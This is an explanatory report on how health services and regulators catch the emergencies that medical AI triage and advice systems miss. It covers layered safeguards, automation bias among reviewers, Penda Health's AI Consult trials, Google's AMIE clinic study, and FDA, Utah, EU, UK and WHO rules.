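A system that passes an acceptance test will still miss some hazards, so a health service needs other ways to catch them. Suppose the man with asthma writes to his clinic's chatbot one evening, and the clinic has added fixed rules, a second automated check, a nurse, advice on when to seek help and a follow-up call. Each of these safeguards can catch hazards that the others miss.

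### One case through six layers

The first safeguard is a set of fixed rules. For example, a rule might send anyone who is still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times to emergency care, whatever the model would advise. Such a rule costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same answer to the same words. But it may miss a phrase like "my blue puffer isn't doing much", and it covers only dangers that someone thought to list. Each added rule also causes some false alarms.

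Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, used fixed rules before it adopted a language model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that these rules, along with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered only some common conditions, and many errors in diagnosis and treatment remained.

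The model processes any text the rules don't match, and it will probably interpret "blue puffer" correctly. It is also cheap, at about $0.04 per patient in Penda's later trial. But it may identify the asthma and still advise waiting a day, as ChatGPT Health did.

A second model, or a probe on the first one, could then check the message again. If two models each miss 20% of emergencies and their errors are unrelated, only 4% of emergencies get past both. If the second model misses half of those the first one missed, 10% get past both. The chatbots in the psychiatric test tended to miss the same patients, so a clinic should not expect a miss rate as low as 4%. Letting either model escalate a case can also increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, together they flag between 10% and 20%.

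A nurse can phone the man and hear how breathless he is, which software reading a message cannot do. The call takes staff time, and it helps only if the nurse sees the message that evening.

If all these checks fail, the reply can still include advice to call an ambulance if he can't finish a sentence or the inhaler stops helping. The main drawback of this advice is some unnecessary visits. It works if he gets worse slowly enough to notice and act, but it doesn't protect him from a sudden collapse.

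A call the next morning would identify him if he were still unwell, but would come too late if he had deteriorated overnight. Clinics can't call everyone, and Penda's call centre sensibly considers next-day calls for patients who seemed more severely ill. But a patient whose danger nobody recognised is unlikely to be among them.

### What a human reviewer gets to see

A nurse who reads only flagged messages cannot catch the hazards the model misses. The hypothetical system from the start of this report flagged 40 of 50 hazards among 1,000 patients and raised 95 false alarms. Suppose a nurse reads those 135 flagged messages and upholds 90% of the true alerts. The nurse will remove many of the false alarms but will also dismiss 4 real hazards, so missed hazards rise from 10 to 14.

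To find the other ten, the nurse would also have to read the 865 unflagged messages. The nurse would then be reading more than seven times as many messages in total, and only about one in 87 of the unflagged messages contains a hazard. A clinic that describes its system as having "human review" should therefore say which cases the human reads.

The timing of physician review also matters. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements. Physicians at the French company Alan rate every reply from its chatbot within 15 minutes. An experimental version of Google's chatbot only takes the patient's history and sends its assessment to a physician, so the patient gets no advice until a physician has seen the case. This keeps the chatbot from falsely reassuring the patient, but the patient has to wait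 for the physician.

### Whether reviewers notice wrong advice

Reviewers who do see a case may accept the model's mistake. This tendency to rely too much on automated advice is called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this bias with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

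Physicians offered correct advice in all six cases scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice in three of the six scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the errors did not affect the three cases with correct advice, the loss on the other three was about twice the average loss across all six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*, about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

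Because the trial had no group without AI, it cannot show whether these physicians would have done better with no advice. It shows only that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct advice. Errors in half of the cases may also be far more frequent than in practice. Frequent errors are easier to notice, so physicians might trust a usually reliable system even more.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that supports that concern, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right, but fewer than half (45.5%) when it was wrong.

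*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had received the chatbot's report from those of physicians who had not. This is somewhat reassuring about routine use but weak evidence about errors, because the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the report or if it had mostly matched what they already thought.

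Clinicians can also reject correct advice. An article in Medical Economics reports that in about 75% of studies on the subject, people distrusted and overrode algorithms even after learning that the algorithm was more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. In the NOHARM trial, physicians left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore help them catch more wrong advice but also lead them to reject more correct advice.

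A better safeguard would have the reviewer record a judgement before seeing the model's, and have the service escalate the case if either indicates danger. This would keep the two judgements separate, but the reviewer would have to assess every case in full. That may be practical for a nurse who is already seeing the patient, but much less so for a service that receives thousands of messages.

### Penda Health's AI Consult

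The most detailed account of adding a model to routine care without overwhelming staff comes from Penda's clinics. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most patients there. The first version of the tool, AI Consult, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version, introduced in January 2025, sends the notes to GPT-4o whenever the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis.

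A green tick means the model flagged no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the visit, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

Penda set the alert levels by writing definitions and examples into the prompt and watching how clinicians reacted. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because Penda considers them essential to a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. Korom and colleagues considered those alerts reasonable but too frequent for busy clinics, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It also stopped the model from asking for tests the clinics couldn't do. These choices set a trade-off between misses and false alarms, although Penda never expressed it as a cost ratio.

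Penda also had to adjust the timing of its alerts. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In an early version, acknowledging one red alert could set off the next, leaving clinicians stuck in a series of pop-ups. Clinicians also waited in case an alert was coming, until Penda added the green tick.

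Even well-tuned alerts had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. The share started at 35 to 40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool often either didn't see the alerts or didn't act on them. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest.

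Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Their visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff were among the researchers.

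A green tick did not guarantee safety. The table shows how often the physicians found an error for each colour of the tool's final response in that category, including responses the clinician could not see.

| Final response | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked visits by risk, but one in five green diagnoses still contained an error. Green responses were also common, so an estimated quarter to a third of all visits with a diagnostic error ended green, based on the widths of the published confidence intervals. A manager who reviewed only the red alerts would have missed these errors, though many were probably minor, and physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

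Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten weeks, two of which involved deaths. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician had no access to the tool. The software had logged several red alerts recommending a closer examination, but did not show them to the clinician. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have access. The tool had recommended giving oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The model had detected the danger in both cases, but its warnings did not reliably reach someone who could act on them.

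In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, describes a warning she acted on. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate, which she could have left unread, led her to listen to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. Correct but unhelpful alerts still take attention, which is why Penda worried that clinicians would start ignoring them.

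### The randomised trial at Penda

The later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult improved patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 patients (2.2%) seen with the tool and 94 (2.0%) seen without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

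The trial rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one. Bilal Mateen, one of its researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment seldom fails in primary care. An expert panel gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

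None of these figures is a miss rate. The review covered only red alerts, so it could not count dangers that the tool had marked green. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral. Its results support using the tool as a second check in ordinary primary care, but provide almost no evidence of how the tool handles emergencies.

### Google's supervised clinic study

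Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini models, at a Boston primary care clinic. AMIE interviewed patients about their symptoms up to five days before an urgent appointment and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended the appointment. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no comparison group.

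A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop a chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the chat caused serious distress, the advice might cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. After each chat, the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient's own clinician then received the transcript and a summary.

No physician had to stop a chat, but Brodeur and colleagues describe three smaller interventions. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected the date of an operation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Two of the three described interventions concerned emergencies, and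 nobody would have been there to step in if the chatbot had been working alone.

None of the 100 chats was stopped, so the 95% upper limit on the rate of such stops is about 3%. The study cannot provide a similar limit for missed emergencies because it included no emergencies. Clinic staff had already decided that these patients did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to direct unstable patients to emergency care in real use "remains unstudied".

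AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of the 98 cases, and independent physicians rated its management plans about as safe as the clinicians'. These results are encouraging for history-taking before a visit. But clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. A service that relied on the clinician to catch AMIE's errors would have lacked that safeguard in more than a quarter of those visits.

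Live supervision also takes a physician's time for every chat, which removes much of the saving from using a chatbot, so it suits a first study better than a large service. *The Lancet* has since published the study (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* reports that a nationwide randomised study with the company Included Health is under way.

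### Finding missed cases after launch

Once a system is in use, staff see each of its false alarms, but its misses are much harder to find. A patient who is wrongly told that an illness can wait may recover by luck, go to another hospital or die at home, and the clinic may never find out.

Complaints and safety reports reveal only a few errors. Penda received 12 safety reports in ten weeks, while physicians who reviewed a random sample of visits found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of those without the tool. Most of those errors would not have justified a safety report, but a clinic that waits for staff to report problems would learn little about them.

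Asking patients is only a partial safeguard. When Penda phoned patients eight days after a visit, about 39% answered. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged their care partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A satisfied patient may therefore have received the wrong treatment.

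The most direct way to estimate how many hazards a system misses is to have clinicians review a random sample of unflagged cases. Suppose a service uses the invented system on 10,000 patients a month, 500 of whom have a hazard. It flags 400 of these and leaves 8,650 patients unflagged, including the 100 it missed. If clinicians review a tenth of the unflagged cases and find 10 hazards, the service can estimate that the system missed about 100 and that its sensitivity is about 80%. Sampling error alone gives that sensitivity estimate a range of roughly 68% to 89%. A sample of only 100 unflagged cases would contain no missed hazards about 31% of the time.

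Reviewers should judge each case before they see the model's answer, or they may agree with its mistakes. To find more misses for the same effort, a service can review a larger share of the cases that fell just below the threshold. It must then weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection, or the estimated miss rate will be too high. It should still sample some cases that the model rated clearly safe, since those may include its most confident errors.

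Even a careful clinician can't detect some dangers from the patient's original message. The service can look for these by linking the records of patients it didn't flag to emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths over the following days. A clinician then has to read each linked case and decide whether better questions or advice could have prevented a delay in care, because the patient may have deteriorated unexpectedly or had an unrelated accident. The records also need to cover other hospitals, because a patient who has lost confidence in the clinic may go elsewhere.

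Linking advice to outcomes is harder for a consumer chatbot, because its provider usually can't see what happened to the user. The provider could ask users for permission to message them the next day, or to use medical records they have already connected. Users who had died or become too ill would not reply to a message, so the provider could not count silence as a good outcome.

Clinics can use a silent mode like Penda's to test changes to a model. They can run the new version in the background on current patients, compare its alerts with the old version's, and have clinicians review the cases where the two versions differ. They should also decide beforehand how many misses would lead them to withdraw the new version.

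### Guidance and changes by providers

Health-system bodies recommend some of these safeguards in general terms. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance in September 2025. They advise hospitals to set up governance for AI, assess risks and bias, train staff, monitor quality after launch and report safety events confidentially. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. It recommends governance committees, training for clinicians and regular performance audits.

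These recommendations cover how an organisation oversees its tools, including through a committee, a training course and an audit, but they set no maximum rate of missed emergencies. A hospital could follow all of them and still use a system that misses a fifth of its emergencies. It would have to set its own limit and make sure that the audit included cases the system did not flag.

Providers have changed their consumer services during 2026, but the changes alone are not evidence that the services miss fewer emergencies. OpenAI's model updates and its newer service, Health in ChatGPT, do not by themselves show whether the man with asthma would now be told to go to hospital. The tests of the Kenyan WhatsApp chatbot before and after its revision are more informative, because repeating the same test shows whether a change fixed the failures that prompted it. However, their nine scenarios are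 too few to establish a low miss rate.

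## What regulators require

No major regulator quite requires suppliers to measure how many hazards their software misses and publish the result. The rules may not cover some of the most widely used systems at all. In the United States, the evidence a product needs depends mainly on who uses it, how urgent the decision is and what its maker says it is for.

### American software that escapes device regulation

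The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts decision support software that meets four conditions, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance of 29 January:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
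3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not replace that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

A supplier can sell exempt software without the FDA's permission and does not have to report figures on missed hazards to the agency. The four conditions for exemption are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is not binding.

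Aneesh Deoras, an FDA official, said at a town hall in March 2026 that language model software may meet the fourth condition if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis for its advice, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

The fourth condition protects patients better from bad recommendations than from missing ones. A doctor can review a model's reasons for continuing a drug, but has nothing to review when the model leaves out a test. The FDA recognises this danger, since its definition of automation bias includes failing to act when the software gives no prompt. Yet most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, which a tool could still make even if it explained all its recommendations well.

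### Time-critical decisions

According to the FDA, a professional who has to act urgently has no time to review the software's reasoning, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition and remains a device. The table pairs some of the agency's examples, taken from the transcript of the guidance in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

| FDA does not regulate, or does not intend to enforce the rules | FDA regulates as a device |
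|---|---|
| Lists approved treatments for a patient's asthma | Alerts staff to a possible stroke or sepsis |
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |

The last two examples on the left give a single answer instead of a list of options, which would normally break the third condition. Since January 2026 the FDA has said that it will not enforce the rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

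By this reasoning, software that sorts emergency department patients by urgency would usually be a device. It is less clear whether a tool that sorts messages to a clinic would be one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. Deoras said that use in acute care does not settle the question, and that some predictions of harm within 24 hours may pass.

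The FDA is strictest where a missed emergency is likely to do the most harm, which fits the cost rule. But whether a tool is regulated depends on the use its supplier describes. A doctor can describe an emergency to a reference tool sold for non-urgent decisions, and that tool may miss it as easily as a regulated one would.

### Software for patients and general-purpose chatbots

Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers cannot use the exemption, because the third condition requires that the recommendations go to a health professional. The FDA therefore counts it as a device even when the situation is not urgent. Under older policies, the agency does not regulate some low-risk software in practice. Covington criticises the 2026 guidance for concentrating on tools for professionals.

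None of the examples in the guidance is a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot's regulatory status depends on its intended use, and *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, warns that marketing claims, references to diseases or the way a product works can each bring low-risk software under FDA oversight. A company that sells a chatbot for writing and coding can argue that it never intended medical use, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about chest pain. That argument is weaker if the company promotes a feature for health questions and the feature tells a man with asthma when to see a doctor. A disclaimer may help the company's case, but it does not protect a user who follows the advice.

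### The evidence for radiology triage software

Once software is a medical device, the FDA can require evidence of how well it works. One example is the FDA's rule for radiology triage software, which checks scans for signs of an urgent condition and notifies a specialist. According to FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, which reproduces the rule, the maker must report test results on diagnostic accuracy and on whether the software gets urgent images reviewed sooner. The maker must also describe the test data, give confidence intervals and break the results down by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

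RAPS's regulatory handbook, *From X-Rays to AI*, reports results for one cleared product, BriefCase, which flags possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. On 619 X-rays, 139 of them positive, BriefCase had a sensitivity of 94.2% (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 97.8%) and a specificity of 90.8% (88.1% to 93.1%). It missed about 8 collapsed lungs and raised about 44 false alarms. It sent notifications in 13.1 seconds on average.

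The rule sets no minimum sensitivity and does not require a statement of how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, so a hospital still has to decide whether 8 misses in 139 are acceptable. But the hospital has both error rates and their margins of error. By comparison, the January 2026 test of ChatGPT Health used four emergency vignettes that outside researchers wrote.

The rule also limits the harm of a miss. The software may not remove any scan from the queue, and radiologists still read every one, so if the software misses a collapsed lung, a radiologist reads the scan in its normal turn. But if a chatbot wrongly reassures a patient, there may be no later review to catch the error.

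### Utah's pilots

States regulate who may practise medicine, and Utah has used that power to let AI do some of a doctor's work. Its Office of AI Policy can waive or adjust a state rule for one company, for up to 12 months at a time, while the office collects evidence. In the first medical pilot, software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for common drugs. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each group of drugs before the software can act alone in that group.

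Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians called 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, physicians therefore questioned 6 or 7 renewals and considered about 9 escalations overly cautious. In most of the questioned cases, a second physician agreed with the software's recommendation.

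One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can respond to the overly cautious decisions by tuning the system to approve more renewals. That would reduce false alarms but probably let more unsafe renewals through, and the published results include no ratio for weighing one kind of error against the other.

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board urged the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that each agreement is "a controlled test" of safety and governance. It later set up a joint working group with the board. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.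 However, a physician was still approving every renewal at that stage.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions. Adults with mild or moderate acne answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the system chooses from a fixed list of topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. In the first, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, with 500 patients, the system prescribes alone and a physician reviews the cases afterwards. In the third, physicians review a sample each week.

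ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which quotes the company, differs on some details. It describes a review by two physicians for each of the first 100 patients. In the third stage, the review covers a 10% sample each month plus every case with an escalation or side effect. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

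### What these reviews can detect

If physicians find no harmful prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the same reasoning as for missed emergencies. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit is 0.6%, so a review of that size gives useful evidence about common errors.

The agreement target is much less informative about rare hazards. Suppose one applicant in 200 has a skin problem that looks like acne but isn't, and that needs a doctor. A system that missed every such patient could still agree with physicians 99.5% of the time. There is also a 61% chance that none of the first 100 patients would have such a problem. If a physician caught the error before the prescription went out, the patient would be unharmed, so the error would not count as an adverse event either. A separate count of missed hazards would reveal these errors.

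Suppose that in the third stage the system issues 250 prescriptions a week and physicians review 25 of them. If a software update made 5% of prescriptions harmful, the first weekly sample would have nearly a three in four chance of including at least one. A monthly review could eventually find as many errors, but more patients would receive harmful prescriptions first. Sampling can therefore reveal that a system has become worse, but it does little to protect individual patients, because a single dangerous prescription has only a 10% chance of being reviewed.

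If physicians review every escalation but only a tenth of the other cases, they will see all the false alarms but few of the missed emergencies, so the company should also follow up with patients who received no warning.

Acne is a sensible place to start because most errors do little harm and a patient can stop using a cream, but it is a poor model for triage. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the pilots have so far excluded emergency and acute care, and that the office demands more evidence as the possible harm grows. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* describes an earlier agreement, from 2024, that did address urgent risk. It required the maker of a wellness app for teenagers to escalate severe cases to trusted adults.

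Other regulators could copy one of Utah's reporting rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy expects companies to publish how often physicians disagree with the AI and how often physicians disagree with one another, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. A 9% disagreement rate with the AI is worrying if two physicians would disagree 2% of the time, but unremarkable if they would disagree 10% of the time.

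A state cannot waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unresolved whether the system in the acne pilot is a medical device and whether it needed the FDA's permission. The system appears to meet the FDA's criteria for a device because it analyses images for a medical purpose and serves patients directly.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa. The software is in Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess products in all three classes before sale. Software that advised the man with asthma could plausibly fall into Class IIb or III. As in the United States, much depends on the purpose the manufacturer declares, so a general-purpose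 chatbot may fall outside the regulation.

The regulation requires clinical evidence that a device's benefits outweigh its risks, but it sets no minimum sensitivity for triage. After launch, the manufacturer must collect data on how the device performs and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. These duties help only if somebody connects a patient's death with the software's advice.

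The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used for emergency patient triage. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that they defined beforehand. Of these regimes, this one comes closest to requiring an agreed operating point, but providers choose the measures and thresholds themselves and could choose overall accuracy as the measure.

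The Act also requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Hospitals must assign oversight to competent staff and monitor the system in use. These duties do not require a hospital to check cases that the system did not flag.

Under the Act's original text, these duties apply to triage systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should have its supplier confirm in the contract which timetable it is following, because a supplier following the later one may not have produced this evidence yet. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but they do not require developers to test medical triage.

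### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still uses device classes based on older European rules, which put much decision support software in Class I. Manufacturers of Class I devices declare for themselves that they comply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents.

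The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers to find out what evidence they should provide for AI products. The first round began in 2024 with five products, including a language model that uses medical guidelines to answer clinicians' questions. Unlike Utah's scheme, the Airlock does not waive rules for participants, so manufacturers still need the usual approval to sell their products.

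The National Health Service (NHS) in England sets the most specific British requirements on missed hazards. It has two mandatory standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires an up-to-date hazard log and a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician.

For a triage chatbot, one entry in the log might be "patient with a severe asthma attack receives advice to wait". The team would record possible causes, such as the patient using slang for the inhaler, and the possible effect, death. It would then rate the hazard by severity and likelihood, list controls, such as a fixed rule for repeated inhaler use, and rate the hazard again with those controls in place.

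A hazard log multiplies severity by likelihood, which is similar to estimating the expected harm from a miss when setting a threshold. But the standards don't specify how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm, and a likelihood rating that isn't based on testing is a guess. Teams may also overlook false alarms unless someone logs crowding or ignored alerts as separate hazards. The standards apply to software in the health service, so they don't protect a person who asks a public chatbot at home.

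### The World Health Organization

In January 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multimodal models, which include today's chatbots. It recommends that developers design models for well-defined tasks with the accuracy those tasks need. It also recommends that governments require independent audits after release, with published results for different groups of patients. An outside auditor would be better placed to look for missed emergencies than the supplier, which has little to gain from finding them. However, the guidance is not binding and gives no figure for acceptable accuracy.

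### Three questions for each regime

| Regime | Cost ratio or minimum sensitivity | Who watches for misses after launch | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, regulated device | Neither in the radiology triage rule, but makers must report accuracy | Manufacturer, which reports deaths and serious injuries | Clinician, hospital or manufacturer, mostly under state law |
| US, exempt software | Neither | Nobody under device law | Clinician, hospital or supplier, mostly under state law |
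| Utah pilots | Neither, but the company must reach a set rate of agreement with physicians | Company, with monthly reports and state audits | Company and the supervising physician |
| European Union | Neither, but the AI Act requires thresholds that the provider sets | Manufacturer, with monitoring by the hospital | Manufacturer for defective products, clinician or hospital for negligence |
| United Kingdom | Neither | Manufacturer and, in the English NHS, the organisation using the software | Clinician or hospital for negligence, manufacturer in some cases |
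| World Health Organization | Neither | Independent auditors, as a recommendation | Left to governments |

Utah's liability rules are the clearest. Every prescription is issued under a human physician's licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own funds. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm. Other companies in the programme can receive capped penalties and safe harbours, but these limit enforcement by the state, not lawsuits by patients.

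A new EU directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some technically complex cases. This should help a patient whom a chatbot wrongly told to wait, though the patient must still show that earlier care would have led to a better outcome.

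A supervising physician's name on the prescription makes it easier to find someone to sue, but it could also make one doctor liable for thousands of decisions he or she never saw. The company that sets the threshold would have a stronger reason to reduce misses if it were liable for most of the harm.

### Stricter rules and access to care

The main argument for stricter rules is that misses are much harder to see than false alarms. Users may abandon a chatbot that sends them to hospital unnecessarily, but they seldom learn that it underestimated a danger, so competition rewards suppliers more for cutting false alarms than for cutting misses. Physicians' groups have also objected to decisions made without a doctor, and John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that such decisions put patients at risk. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*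 (2026) reports that critics fear AI will miss warning signs a physician would notice.

American policy, by contrast, has moved toward less regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, report that the FDA's commissioner said the January revisions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They add that the agency took the unusual step of issuing the revisions without asking for public comment.

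Delay also harms patients who have no doctor to turn to. Nolla says that about one in three Americans live where health care is hard to reach. Doctronic's co-founder attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to people not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to the difficulty of getting a prescription. Both companies gain from these arguments, and three months into the Doctronic pilot Utah had no robust evidence of benefit. But the reasoning is sound, because a system that is worse than a good doctor can still help someone who would otherwise get no care.

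Suppose people without a doctor miss 32% of their own emergencies, about the rate for laypeople in the review by Kopka and colleagues, and a chatbot would reduce that to 20%. Delaying the chatbot would mean 12 more missed emergencies for every 100 that occur during the delay. This calculation assumes that people understand and follow the advice, which they often failed to do in the trial by Bean and colleagues. If the chatbot did not improve their decisions, delaying it would not cause any more missed emergencies.

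A fixed minimum sensitivity could also do harm, because a developer could meet it by sending nearly everyone to hospital. Needless trips are hardest on people who live far from a hospital or cannot afford the bill. Regulators could avoid the incentive to over-refer by requiring suppliers to publish their rates of both missed emergencies and false alarms, and to have clinicians review a sample of unflagged cases.

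The access argument is stronger for refills and acne treatment than for advice on urgency. Patients in Utah could not get refills or acne treatment from an AI system without the state's permission. But anyone can already ask a chatbot about chest pain, and requiring its maker to publish a miss rate would not take the chatbot away.
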